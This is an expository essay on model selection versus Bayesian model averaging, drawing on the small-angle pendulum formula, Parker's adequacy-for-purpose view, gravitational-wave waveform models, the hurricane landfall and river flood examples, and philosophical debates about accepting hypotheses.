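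People still use the small-angle formula in applications. If it counts as an outdated theory, Scorzato's 2016 claim about such theories, that "we would never use them in any application", is false.

One solution is to treat the formula as a law in its own right instead of deriving it from Newton's laws. It is then very short and belongs to the state of the art, but it applies only to small swings of pendulums. This would suit a clockmaker who had no other use for mechanics.

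Treating the small-angle formula as a result of the exact theory is more convincing. Newton's laws imply that the formula is accurate to within 1% for swings of up to about 23 degrees. Deriving this takes no extra assumption, because the statement includes the size of the error. The formula is then a way of calculating with the exact theory rather than a rival model, so using it doesn't mean accepting a different theory. This works only if we can determine the size of the error from the exact theory.

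People use the formula because it makes the calculation easier, but Scorzato denies that ease of derivation is a separate reason to prefer a model. He imagines two equally accurate models, one with simpler assumptions and the other with easier derivations. He argues that if the easier derivations had produced more accurate results, the second model would already count as more accurate, and if they have not, its advantage is only hypothetical. He says he knows of no real counterexample.

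His argument works well when calculation limits what scientists can predict. If nobody can derive a result from the exact theory, the theory makes no prediction there, so it counts as very inaccurate. For this reason, Scorzato in 2016 kept some theories based on Newton's mechanics in the state of the art where nobody could yet derive the relevant results from a more fundamental theory.

The pendulum is different, because mathematicians worked out the exact period long ago. The small-angle formula's only advantage over the exact theory is that it saves effort. Scorzato could reply that he is explaining which models scientists accept, not which ones they calculate with. That defends his definition fairly, but it means that "simplest" in the precision rule often has to mean quickest to compute or easiest to use. Scientists who apply the rule should say which meaning they intend, because different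 meanings can lead to different models.

### Adequacy for a purpose

Philosophers have developed a broader version of the precision rule. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that scientists should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. A model is adequate in a given type of use if the people using it are very likely to achieve their goal. That depends on the model's target, its users, their method and their circumstances, as well as on the goal itself. The precision rule covers the case where the goal is to predict something to within a given error.

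A model can be accurate, meaning it matches its target well, and still be inadequate. For example, its equations may be too complex for the user to find an explanation in them, or it may amplify errors in the estimated starting conditions.

Conversely, a model with large errors can be adequate if the errors cancel. Evaluators often cannot check adequacy one aspect at a time, as they can with accuracy, because an error in one component may be harmless or even necessary given the errors in another. They also need to know how a model is supposed to succeed before they can tell how closely its intermediate results should match observations. A model that is adequate in one setting can also fail in another. For example, a weather model may forecast well but become inadequate when forecasters have less information about the starting conditions.

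Parker gives the example of a model of the Rhine delta that Haasnoot and colleagues built in 2014 to compare Dutch water policies up to the end of the century. It had to run fast enough for the researchers to explore many policies within a five-year programme. They checked, among other things, whether it correctly showed when lakes were above or below the levels at which serious damage begins. This tolerance is sensible because an error that does not cross a damage threshold hardly affects the choice of policy. But Parker notes that the researchers did not explain why passing these checks was enough.

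Parker answers several objections, including that adequacy is often too hard to establish. The philosopher Joel Katzav has proposed that climate scientists should ask only whether a model's results are real possibilities, roughly outcomes we have no good reason to exclude. Parker replies that showing something is a real possibility is itself a purpose, and that scientists who cannot establish adequacy for one purpose can try an easier one. This is reasonable advice when no model meets the tolerance, but it does not help an engineer who needs results within 0.1%.

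Another objection is that scientists sometimes want an accurate representation for its own sake. Parker replies that this can be a purpose too. The reply protects the view, but if any aim counts as a purpose, hardly any practice could conflict with it.

Another objection is that users' failings should not count against a good model. Parker replies that the model is inadequate only in that type of use, and that the best remedy may be to improve the method. Critics might also say that accuracy will be what matters once computers are fast enough. Parker answers that human limitations will remain and that scientists need models that work today. The pendulum supports this, since any computer can now calculate its exact period, yet people still use the small-angle formula.

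Parker's analysis implies a practical problem when different people build and use a model. The builders know where its errors are large and which ones cancel, while the users know what they need to predict and how much error they can accept. If the builders publish only the simplest model that meets their own tolerance, a user with a stricter one cannot recover the accuracy the builders gave up. The builders would do better to publish several models from the Pareto front, with the errors of each under different conditions.

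### Putting a price on precision

Statisticians have formalised the idea that a model only has to be good enough. In *The Choice of Variables in Multiple Regression* (1968), Dennis Lindley considered a forecaster who must pay to measure each predictor and chooses the set that minimises the expected loss from prediction errors plus the cost of measurement.

Suppose an outcome equals x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus noise with a variance of 1. Both predictors have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Someone who measures only x₁ should predict 1.45x₁, because x₁ also carries information about x₂. Leaving out x₂ raises the expected squared error from 1 to 1.0475. If each unit of squared error costs £100, measuring x₂ is worthwhile only if it costs less than £4.75. If the predictors were uncorrelated, leaving out x₂ would raise the expected squared error to 1.25, and the measurement would be worth up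 to £25.

The forecaster in this example can select the smaller model without ever believing that x₂ has no effect. The smaller model is a cheap way to use the larger one, and if measurements were free, the forecaster would use both predictors. Lindley's method also avoids the precision rule's sharp cut-off, where an error just inside the tolerance is ignored and one just outside it disqualifies the model. But it requires someone to quantify the loss from errors, which is often harder than naming a tolerance.

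The one-standard-error rule, which Leo Breiman and colleagues introduced in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*, sets a tolerance without accounting for costs. It selects the simplest model whose estimated error on held-out data is within one standard error of the lowest. Suppose models with 4, 7 and 12 terms have estimated errors of 10.9, 10.2 and 10.0, and the standard error of the lowest figure is 1.0. The limit is 11.0, so the rule selects the model with 4 terms. With four times as much data, the standard error would fall to about 0.5 and the limit to 10.5, so the rule would select the model with 7 terms if the estimates stayed the same.

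This tolerance depends on how much data the researchers have rather than on what the application needs. It can also be too generous. Models tested on the same cases tend to do well or badly together, so researchers can estimate the difference between two models' errors more precisely than either error alone. If each estimate has a standard error of 1.0 and their correlation is 0.9, the difference has a standard error of only 0.45. The 0.9 gap between the models with 4 and 12 terms is two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the larger model predicts better.

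Projection prediction starts with a reference model that includes everything the researchers think might matter. They then fit smaller models to its predictions instead of to the original data, and choose the smallest one that predicts nearly as well. In the example with two predictors, the projected model is again 1.45x₁. Its typical error is 2.3% higher than the reference model's, so the researchers would accept it if they allowed an increase of 5%. If the predictors were uncorrelated, the increase would be 12%, and they would keep both predictors.

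Fitting to the reference model's predictions reduces the risk of choosing a small model that only matches noise in the data. The method that did well in Riha and colleagues' test with 50 predictors works this way. The reference model can even be a Bayesian model average, in which case researchers average first and then select a single model that closely matches the average's predictions. However, the selected model can only be as good as the reference, because it also reproduces the reference's errors.

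### How accurate a gravitational-wave model must be

Astronomers who study gravitational waves can calculate a tolerance from a signal's strength. When two black holes collide, they send out ripples in space that detectors such as LIGO in the United States can measure. Astronomers infer the black holes' masses and spins by comparing the signal with the waveforms that different models predict.

General relativity determines the correct waveform, but computing it requires "numerical relativity" simulations. According to *Incorporation of model accuracy in gravitational-wave Bayesian inference* (Hoy, Akçay and colleagues, 2024), these simulations take millions of hours of processor time, and only several thousand exist. A typical analysis evaluates about 100 million waveforms, so astronomers have to use approximate models. This fits Scorzato's account of derivation well, because for most combinations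 of masses and spins, no one has yet derived a prediction from the exact theory.

Astronomers measure a model's error by its mismatch, which is 0 if the model's waveform has the same shape as the true one and 1 if the two have nothing in common. Let ρ be the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how strong the signal is. If two waveforms have the same strength, the squared distance between them is 2ρ² times the mismatch. Using the wrong one lowers the log-likelihood by half that distance on average:

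loss in log-likelihood = ρ² × mismatch

A cautious standard allows a loss of at most half a nat, so the mismatch can be no larger than 1/(2ρ²). Doubling the signal strength divides this limit by four.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Largest tolerable mismatch |
|---|---|
| 8 (a typical threshold for detection) | 0.0078 |
| 20 | 0.0013 |
| 40 | 0.0003 |

A single model with a mismatch of 0.001 is therefore accurate enough for signals with a signal-to-noise ratio up to about 22. Below that, noise hides the model's errors, so averaging it with other models would add work for little benefit. A model with a mismatch of 0.01 is not accurate enough even for signals at the detection threshold.

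In *Assessing and marginalizing over compact binary coalescence waveform systematics with RIFT* (2020), Jan, Yelikar and colleagues showed that such errors can matter for ordinary signals. They simulated 100 signals with one model and analysed them with another. The mismatch between the two models was typically just below 0.01, and most of the signals were no stronger than typical detections, but the inferred properties were often substantially wrong.

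As expected, the two models' results also differed most for the strongest signals. The statistical error in a mass or spin is inversely proportional to the signal's strength, while a bias from the model stays about the same. A bias of half a standard deviation at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 becomes two standard deviations at 40. Combining many signals has a similar effect if the bias is always in the same direction, because averaging 100 signals reduces the statistical error tenfold but leaves the bias unchanged. A model that is accurate enough for one collision may therefore not be accurate enough for a study of the whole population of black holes.

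### Evidence and known accuracy

Astronomers can use BMA to average results from several waveform models, with the marginal likelihoods (which they call "evidence") as weights. In Jan and colleagues' tests, averaging two models worked well when one of the two had generated each signal and both were equally likely to have done so, conditions under which BMA's main premise holds.

However, the evidence (marginal likelihood) is a poor guide to which waveform model is more accurate. Hoy (2022), in *Accelerating Multi-Model Bayesian Inference, Model Selection and Systematic Studies*, simulated a signal with the model NRSur7dq4 and analysed it with that model and two others. With equal priors, NRSur7dq4 received a probability of 0.38, while the less accurate IMRPhenomXPHM received 0.58. The best fit from NRSur7dq4 was better, but IMRPhenomXPHM had a slightly higher marginal likelihood.

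The example is only limited evidence against BMA, because it covers one signal and a probability of 0.38 does not exclude a model. It does show that the signal contained little information about which model was right, whereas comparisons with numerical relativity had already clearly favored NRSur7dq4. Over the relevant range of masses and spins, its mismatch was about 0.001, compared with 0.015 for its rival.

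Shifting an inaccurate model's parameters can recover most of its lost likelihood, so that it fits the signal well but gives the wrong masses or spins. This may be why Jan and colleagues found no strong link between the evidence for one model over another and how much the two models disagree.

Hoy therefore tried a prior based on accuracy, with weights of 0.6 for NRSur7dq4, 0.3 for IMRPhenomXPHM and 0.1 for the third model. This raised the probability of the model that had generated the signal from 0.38 to 0.54. For a real signal from January 2020, it raised the probability of NRSur7dq4 from 0.30 to 0.53.

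Hoy and colleagues went further by letting the prior vary with the black holes' properties, since a model can be accurate for some masses and spins and inaccurate for others. At each combination of parameter values, a model's weight is proportional to 1/mismatch⁴. The analysis uses one model at a time, most often the most accurate one for those values.

The test used a simulated collision with strongly tilted spins and a signal-to-noise ratio of 40. SEOBNRv5PHM had the smallest mismatch; IMRPhenomTPHM's was about 1.8 times as large and IMRPhenomXPHM's three times as large. Raising these ratios to the fourth power gives factors of about 10 and 81, so the analysis used SEOBNRv5PHM 90% of the time. IMRPhenomTPHM had the highest evidence, so ordinary BMA favoured it and produced inaccurate spin estimates.

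| Test | Result of weighting by accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated collision with strongly tilted spins | True spins inside the 90% region, least bias | Evidence weights gave inaccurate spins; equal weights gave wider ranges for the masses |
| Simulated collision where little difference was expected | Similar to the other methods | Most 90% ranges contained the true values |
| Simulated collision with very unequal masses | Closer to the true values | Evidence weights again favoured a less accurate model |
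| Real signal GW191109 | 69% probability that the heavier black hole exceeds about 65 solar masses | 51% in the original analysis with equal weights |

The threshold of 65 solar masses matters because, under some theories, a collapsing star cannot leave a heavier black hole. A heavier one might instead have formed from an earlier merger. Nobody knows the true mass in GW191109, so the higher probability is not a test of the method, although it agrees with an earlier analysis that used NRSur7dq4 alone.

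In the first test, the new method used about 30% less computing time than running the three models separately. When Hoy and colleagues removed SEOBNRv5PHM, the remaining model with the higher evidence was also the more accurate one, and the two ways of weighting agreed.

The evidence for an advantage over BMA comes from three simulated signals without noise. Hoy and colleagues tried several formulas and chose the fourth power because it performed best. With a second power, SEOBNRv5PHM's share in the first test would have been about 70% instead of 90%. The weights are relative, so they can favour the best of several models that are all too inaccurate. Comparing each mismatch with 1/(2ρ²) would reveal that problem.

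In the first test, a single model, NRSur7dq4, recovered the true properties more accurately than any of the combinations. Hoy and colleagues had left it out of the candidates because they used it in place of numerical relativity to measure the others' errors. But for one simulated collision in which one black hole was four times as heavy as the other, they estimate that their method would choose SEOBNRv5PHM about 140 times as often as NRSur7dq4, which implies that SEOBNRv5PHM's mismatch is about 3.4 times smaller. A scientist who selects a single model may therefore need a different one for different regions of parameter space.

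### Who sets the threshold

Much of the judgement in applying the precision rule lies in setting the tolerance. People can propose a tolerance that favours the model they already prefer, such as 3% for B or 6% for A. Parker notes that in some branches of engineering, teams fix the requirement in advance, for example that a component's results must be within 5% of the observed values. This makes it harder to tailor the tolerance to a particular model.

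A tolerance is still easier to defend than a general rate for trading accuracy against simplicity, because people who know nothing about the models can discuss how late a clock may run or how high a river may rise. But two users can reasonably choose different tolerances, so the rule selects the best model only for a particular purpose.

The model's error is uncertain too. Suppose the tolerance is 3% and a model's true typical error is 3.3%. In a test on 20 cases with normally distributed errors, the model has about a 32% chance of appearing to qualify. If ten such models were tested independently, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one appeared to qualify. Someone who searches through many simple models should therefore leave a margin or test the chosen model again on new data.

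### New uses and new conditions

A model chosen for one use often ends up in another. Scorzato argues that nobody can define a model's scope in a future-proof way, because the model may fail in circumstances that we cannot yet imagine. Someone who adopts the small-angle formula for swings of 10 degrees accepts an error of 0.19%. If a colleague later uses it at 60 degrees, the error is 6.8%.

Scorzato adds that traditional scientific models usually state their domain in measurable quantities, so a scientist can check whether a case falls inside it, as the colleague could by checking the angle, and decline to predict if it doesn't. He considers this check much harder for deep neural networks, because researchers do not know which features of the data the network relies on.

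Extrapolation is a more serious problem when a model's error can be estimated only from past cases. For the pendulum, Newton's laws give the error of the small-angle formula at any angle, even an untested one. Engineers had no such theory for the O-rings on Challenger. If one of Draper's three curves had met a given tolerance on the earlier flights, the other two probably would have met it too. The rule would then have picked a simple curve, such as the logit model, without any information about its error at 31°F.

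Parker describes a similar difficulty with models of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Scientists cannot wait for an accident, so they test the model on other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, a good result is only weak evidence that the model will be adequate.

### Several models within the tolerance

More than one model may meet the requirement, and they may be too close in complexity to rank. If each is within the tolerance for the case at hand, the choice between them hardly matters. For example, two predictions within 3 units of the truth differ by at most 6 units. Any weighted average of them is also within 3 units of the truth, so averaging is acceptable but unnecessary, and the scientist can use whichever model takes fewer resources.

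This also gives a simple check for new cases. If two models that qualified on past data now differ by more than twice the tolerance, at least one of them is wrong by more than the tolerance. Suppose the engineers before the Challenger launch had needed the probability of erosion to within 0.1. At 31°F the logit and quadratic models differed by 0.36, so at least one was wrong by more than the engineers could accept. The logit model alone would not have revealed this. The check requires only running the rival models on the new case before relying on the chosen one, but it can miss an error that all the models share.

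## Reasons to keep one model other than accuracy

A scientist who compares rival models to check a forecast may still want a single model for other work, such as explaining what happened or teaching. Sprenger (2009), in *Statistics between inductive logic and empirical science*, argues that the choice of statistical method depends on the goal, which may be to make a decision, predict an event or describe a mechanism. Averaging could therefore be the right choice for a forecast but not for another purpose.

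### Explaining with one mechanism

The argument from explanation has three premises:

1. To explain an event is to describe the mechanism that produced it.
2. Rival models describe different mechanisms, and only one of them was at work.
3. An average of the models' predictions describes none of these mechanisms.

Conclusion: a scientist who wants to explain the event must choose one model.

In 1965, biochemists disagreed about how cells make ATP. A biochemist could have given equal weight to Slater's hypothesis of a chemical intermediate and Mitchell's hypothesis of a proton gradient, and averaged their forecasts for the next experiment. But the average would not have described any way for a cell to make ATP.

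The best reply is that nobody has to choose between the hypotheses yet. BMA uses each model's own forecast and weight, so the biochemist still has both mechanisms and a probability for each. Saying that the mechanism may involve either a gradient or a chemical is less satisfying than either hypothesis alone, but it fairly described the evidence in 1965.

The second premise can also be false. At the harbour where sea winds and land winds each blew on half the nights, both mechanisms contributed to the fog. The correct explanation was a larger model containing both, so choosing either model alone would have been a mistake.

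*Position* (2026), which proposes training AI language models to be consistent with themselves, says that an explanation must be simpler than the system it explains, because otherwise it only restates the predictions. For example, an AI model may predict the positions of planets very accurately, but researchers would still want it to state the rules of the planets' motion. By this standard, an average of ten models is a poor explanation because it is more complex than any of the ten.

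### Two goals, two answers

Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2007), in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, treat finding the most probable theory as a goal of science at least comparable in importance to prediction. In slides from the same year, *MML and statistically consistent invariant (objective?) Bayesian probabilistic inference*, Dowe notes that inference typically uses one model, while prediction may average several.

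To find the one model, they recommend minimum message length (MML), a method that the computer scientist Chris Wallace and colleagues developed starting in 1968. Like its close relative, minimum description length, it picks the model that gives the shortest two-part message. For models without free parameters, this is the most probable model. MML picks one model even when the difference is small. If the three river models had no free parameters, for example, it would pick the rainfall model, whose message would be only 0.51 nats shorter than the snowmelt model's.

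Continuous parameters complicate the search for a single most probable theory, because each of their infinitely many possible values has a probability of zero. We could take the peak of the posterior instead, but its position depends on how we describe the parameter. After seven heads in ten tosses, with a uniform prior on the probability of heads, the posterior for that probability peaks at 0.70. If we use the log odds of heads instead, the peak corresponds to a probability of 0.67. Strict minimum message length (MML) avoids this by allowing only a limited list of parameter values, chosen to make the expected message as short as possible, so the answer does not depend on how we describe the parameter.

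Dowe and colleagues also argue that the best answer for prediction can be wrong for inference. They cite the Neyman–Scott problem, in which every new group of data brings a new unknown. Suppose an astronomer measures the brightness of many stars, twice each, using an instrument whose errors have a variance of 1, and knows nothing else about the stars. The best forecast for a third reading of a star is the mean of its first two. That mean has an error variance of 0.5, and the third reading has its own error variance of 1, so the forecast should have a variance of 1.5. But 1.5 is too high as an estimate of the instrument's error variance, however many stars the astronomer measures.

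In the example, a single number cannot serve both goals. The astronomer can still average, because a Bayesian can report an error variance of about 1 and forecast with 1.5.

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) reviews AI systems that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their beliefs, and argues that science needs explicit theories as well as blended predictions. He suggests that such a system could use stacking to predict and MML to search for compact laws, which it would then test. He reports no trial of this combination. He also acknowledges that if the true model is not among the candidates, MML cannot make up for its absence, and the shortest message may still contain a bad explanation.

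### Accepting a theory or giving it a probability

BMA gives every model a probability without accepting any of them. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether science can work this way. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, they must decide how much evidence is enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be, so Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgements.

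Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the same reasoning to argue that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus and could be given to children or to pet monkeys. If a safe dose does 1 unit of good, and a contaminated dose does 1,000 units of harm to a child and 10 to a monkey, a doctor should use the batch only if the probability that it is safe is above 0.999, but a vet needs only 0.91. At a probability of 0.99, the vet should use the batch and the doctor should not, so a scientist who either accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe will mislead one of them.

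Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report probabilities and let users make their own decisions, which is what a scientist who uses BMA does. The precision rule also lets users decide, but each user selects a model to suit their own tolerance.

Jeffrey admitted "great difficulties" with this view. It needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, and such a theory would be hard to apply. It also does not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism as laws, with no probability attached. Rudner had also objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.99 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest. Sprenger adds that it is unclear what a model's probability means when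 every candidate is false.

King nevertheless takes a view close to Jeffrey's, and describes established knowledge as hypotheses to which scientists assign high probabilities.

The philosopher Isaac Levi answered both Rudner and Jeffrey in 1960. According to Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, Levi held that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting a hypothesis differs from acting on it. A person can accept a hypothesis without any practical aim, so the consequences of a mistake in a particular use need not determine how much evidence is required. Audi agrees and gives the example of a scientist who accepts that a drug is not toxic but keeps testing it and opposes its general use until there is more evidence.

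This is a good defence of acceptance, but it gives little support to forecasting with one model. Audi distinguishes whether a hypothesis is acceptable from whether it is reasonable to act on, given its probability. The second question applies to a forecast that guides action, so the probabilities of the rival models still matter.

Acceptance also needs a rule, and a simple probability threshold leads to a paradox. Audi considers the rule of accepting any hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.999. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, someone following this rule would accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, although one must win. Scientists who applied the rule to 1,000 equally probable models, one of which is true, would likewise accept that each model is false.

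According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. Acceptance also requires a commitment to keep working within the theory. A physicist can therefore explain events in terms of electrons without believing that electrons exist. The encyclopedia cites a survey by Beebe and Dellsén (2020), who suggest that scientists' attitudes largely fit this account.

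Van Fraassen's account works well for theories that differ only about what nobody can observe. It does not help with the river models, because they give different chances of a flood. Someone who forecasts 0.61 does not believe the rainfall model's 0.9 is right, and so does not believe the model is empirically adequate. Physicists do not believe classical mechanics is empirically adequate either, since they know some of its observable predictions are false. The philosopher Richard Healey has argued that scientists can accept a theory without believing even that it is empirically adequate, and a scientist who selects an approximate model needs this weaker kind of acceptance.

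### A landfall in the sea

Another reason to keep one model is that its predictions are coherent with each other, because they all follow from the same assumptions, while averages of several models' predictions may not be.

Suppose a hurricane is approaching a wide bay with a port on each side, 200 km apart. One model, with a weight of 0.6, predicts landfall at the western port, and the other, with a weight of 0.4, predicts it at the eastern port. The weighted mean of the two positions is 80 km from the western port, in open water. Averaging has therefore produced an impossible landfall from two possible ones.

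Keeping the full distribution corrects the forecast. BMA gives a 60% chance of landfall at the western port, a 40% chance at the eastern port and no chance in between, so the authorities can prepare both ports. The full BMA forecast never puts the landfall at sea, because if every model gives an event zero probability, their average does too.

The difficulty comes back when somebody asks for a single position:

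| Single forecast | Root-mean-square distance from the landfall | Mean distance from the landfall | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, in the bay | 98 km | 96 km | 0% |
| Western port | 126 km | 80 km | 60% |
| Eastern port | 155 km | 120 km | 40% |

The weighted mean has the lowest squared error, although it is certain to be wrong. The western port has the lowest mean distance from the landfall, the measure the US National Hurricane Center uses for track errors. Which position is better depends on its use. A relief ship that must be within 125 km of the landfall should wait at the weighted mean, because neither port is more than 120 km away. A rescue team that can go to only one port should go to the western one.

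Averaged predictions can also violate a law that connects two quantities. If two equally weighted models predict circular storms with radii of 100 and 200 km, the mean radius is 150 km and the mean area is about 78,500 km². But a circle with a radius of 150 km has an area of only about 70,700 km². Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues (2018), in *Supporting information to "Model averaging in ecology"*, cite Jensen's inequality, the general result behind this. When a relationship is curved, averaging before a calculation generally gives a different result from averaging after it, as in the example of squaring the coin's probability.

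Averaged forecasts still satisfy laws that only add quantities up, as long as each model has the same weight for every quantity. Suppose that one model divides 10 mm of rain into 6 mm of runoff and 4 mm of evaporation, and another divides 20 mm into 15 and 5. With equal weights, the averages are 15 mm of rain, 10.5 mm of runoff and 4.5 mm of evaporation, so runoff and evaporation still add up to the rain. But a forecaster who weights the models by their record on each quantity might give the first model a weight of 0.8 for runoff and 0.5 for rain and evaporation. The runoff forecast is then 7.8 mm, and runoff and evaporation add up to 2.7 mm less than the rain.

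A user who needs one set of numbers that fit together, for example to design a drainage system, has a reason to take them from one model. This does not justify ignoring the other models, because the user can run the design calculation once with each model and average the results. This takes more work, but the numbers in each calculation still obey every physical law they did before.

### Averaged parameters

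Averaged parameters are harder to defend than averaged predictions because, as Draper noted, a parameter's meaning can change from model to model. In an earlier example, the outcome was x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus noise, and the two predictors had a correlation of 0.9. In the model with both predictors, the slope of x₁ is 1, which is the effect of changing x₁ while x₂ stays fixed. In the model with x₁ alone, the slope is 1.45 because it also includes the effect of the change in x₂ that usually accompanies a change in x₁. Averaging the two slopes equally gives 1.225, which measures neither effect.

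Averaging the slope of x₂ is also a problem because one model doesn't include x₂. The average is 0.25 if the missing slope counts as zero and 0.5 if only the models that include x₂ are averaged, and Dormann and colleagues point out that these cannot both be right.

If the models are linear, these averaged coefficients can safely be used as a shortcut for prediction. The formula 1.225x₁ + 0.25x₂ gives exactly the average of the two models' predictions. The shortcut can fail for models with curved responses, such as the logit model. If two logit models give log-odds of 0 and 4, their probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. Averaging the log-odds first gives 0.88. With log-odds of 0 and 1, the two methods differ by less than 0.01, and Dormann and colleagues consider the shortcut often acceptable in practice.

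They also report that averaged parameters were regularly closer to the truth than single-model estimates. They attribute this to the zeros, which pull estimates down and so offset model selection's tendency to exaggerate effects. They think methods designed to shrink estimates are a sounder way to get the same benefit. Averaging a parameter over several runs of the same model is different, because the parameter means the same thing in every run.

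Selecting one model makes a parameter's meaning clear but not necessarily useful. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LEGO sets. The estimated relationship between a set's price and the minimum age on its box can be positive, negative or zero, depending on whether the model includes features such as the number and weight of the pieces. A scientist who reports one of these estimates must say which other features the model holds fixed.

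### Testing, teaching and cost

Scientists may also keep one model because it is easier to refute than an average. Suppose one model gives a positive experimental result a probability of 0.9 and a rival gives it 0.1. A negative result would count heavily against the first model. With equal weights, the average probability is 0.5, so neither result would count against the average.

However, scientists should test the individual models instead of the average. King advises choosing experiments whose outcomes have very different probabilities under competing hypotheses, which requires at least two hypotheses. In this example, either result changes the odds between the models by a factor of nine. King also notes that a failed prediction rarely refutes a theory outright, because an instrument or a background assumption may be at fault. Scientists then need rival explanations to judge what went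 wrong.

Teaching, auditing and running a model seem to favour simplicity as well. Dubova and colleagues reviewed how reliably simple models have such practical virtues, and found exceptions to each:

| Virtue | Where simplicity helps | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | Simple decision trees have helped doctors to prioritise accident victims | A curve with one parameter can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant |
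| Guides research | Scientists can more easily adapt a simple model and foresee its implications | In a simulation, scientists with oversimplified models learned more from random experiments than from ones they designed |
| Cheap to run | A model with fewer variables usually needs less memory and computing | A neural network can replace slow simulations of a simpler chemical model |

People can also misread very simple models. The review cites a study in which academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a regression with one variable. Conversely, scientists can understand a model of working memory with thousands of artificial neurons when they think about it in terms of brain areas.

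The review collects examples and does not measure how often simplicity fails. It accepts that simplicity often goes with these virtues. The simulation of experiments produced the most surprising result, but it assumed that every scientist's model had the wrong structure, so it is weak evidence about fields with good models.

Most of the exceptions are also about how simple a model is, rather than how many models a scientist uses, so the strength of the practical argument for one model depends on which model it is. A large neural network is one model, yet it may be much harder to audit than an average of three short regressions. An auditor can check the three formulas and their weights, but may not know what to check in the network.

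A single model takes less computation to run than an average, but scientists can sometimes compress the average into one model, as in projection prediction. Dubova and colleagues describe a similar strategy for complex models. They cite studies in which simple models distilled from complex ones were just as accurate as the complex ones, while simple models learned directly from the data captured less of its structure. In one application, psychologists fitted a complex model to about 40 million moral decisions, then used it to improve a simpler theory of moral judgement.

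### Forecasting with many models and explaining with one

Many scientists could average models to make forecasts and use a single model to explain them. Climate scientists already combine dozens of models in their forecasts. Dubova and colleagues note that researchers have so far used such ensembles mainly for prediction, and see promise in exploring whether they can also improve understanding.

The practice is inconsistent if explaining an event with a model means being certain that the model is true. Someone certain of the rainfall model should forecast a flood with a probability of 0.9, not 0.61. Someone who used both probabilities might pay £90 for a bet that returns £100 if the river floods, then sell it for £61, losing £29 whether or not the river floods.

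The person can avoid the inconsistency by offering the rainfall model only as the most probable explanation, with a probability of 0.5. But the rainfall model alone does not then explain the forecast of 0.61, because a full explanation must also include snowmelt and tides.

Winsberg and Harvard (2024), in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, suggest a looser standard. Like Parker, they judge a model by its adequacy for a purpose. They compare models to subway maps, which leave out distances and curves because passengers only need to know where to change trains. A traveller can use different maps for different purposes without contradiction. The comparison suits approximations such as the small-angle formula for a pendulum. It suits rival explanations less well, because the river models give conflicting explanations of why the river rises, while a subway map and a street map are consistent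 about where the stations are.

The disagreement matters once someone uses the explanation to make a decision. Suppose the warehouse owner can pay £50,000 for drains that would prevent a flood if the rainfall model is true but do nothing otherwise. A flood would destroy £100,000 of stock. If the owner relies on the rainfall model alone, the drains save an expected £90,000 and are worth buying. But the model has only a 0.5 probability of being true, so the expected saving is £45,000, which is less than the drains cost. The owner can still give rainfall as the most likely cause of a flood, but should average over all three models before paying for a remedy.
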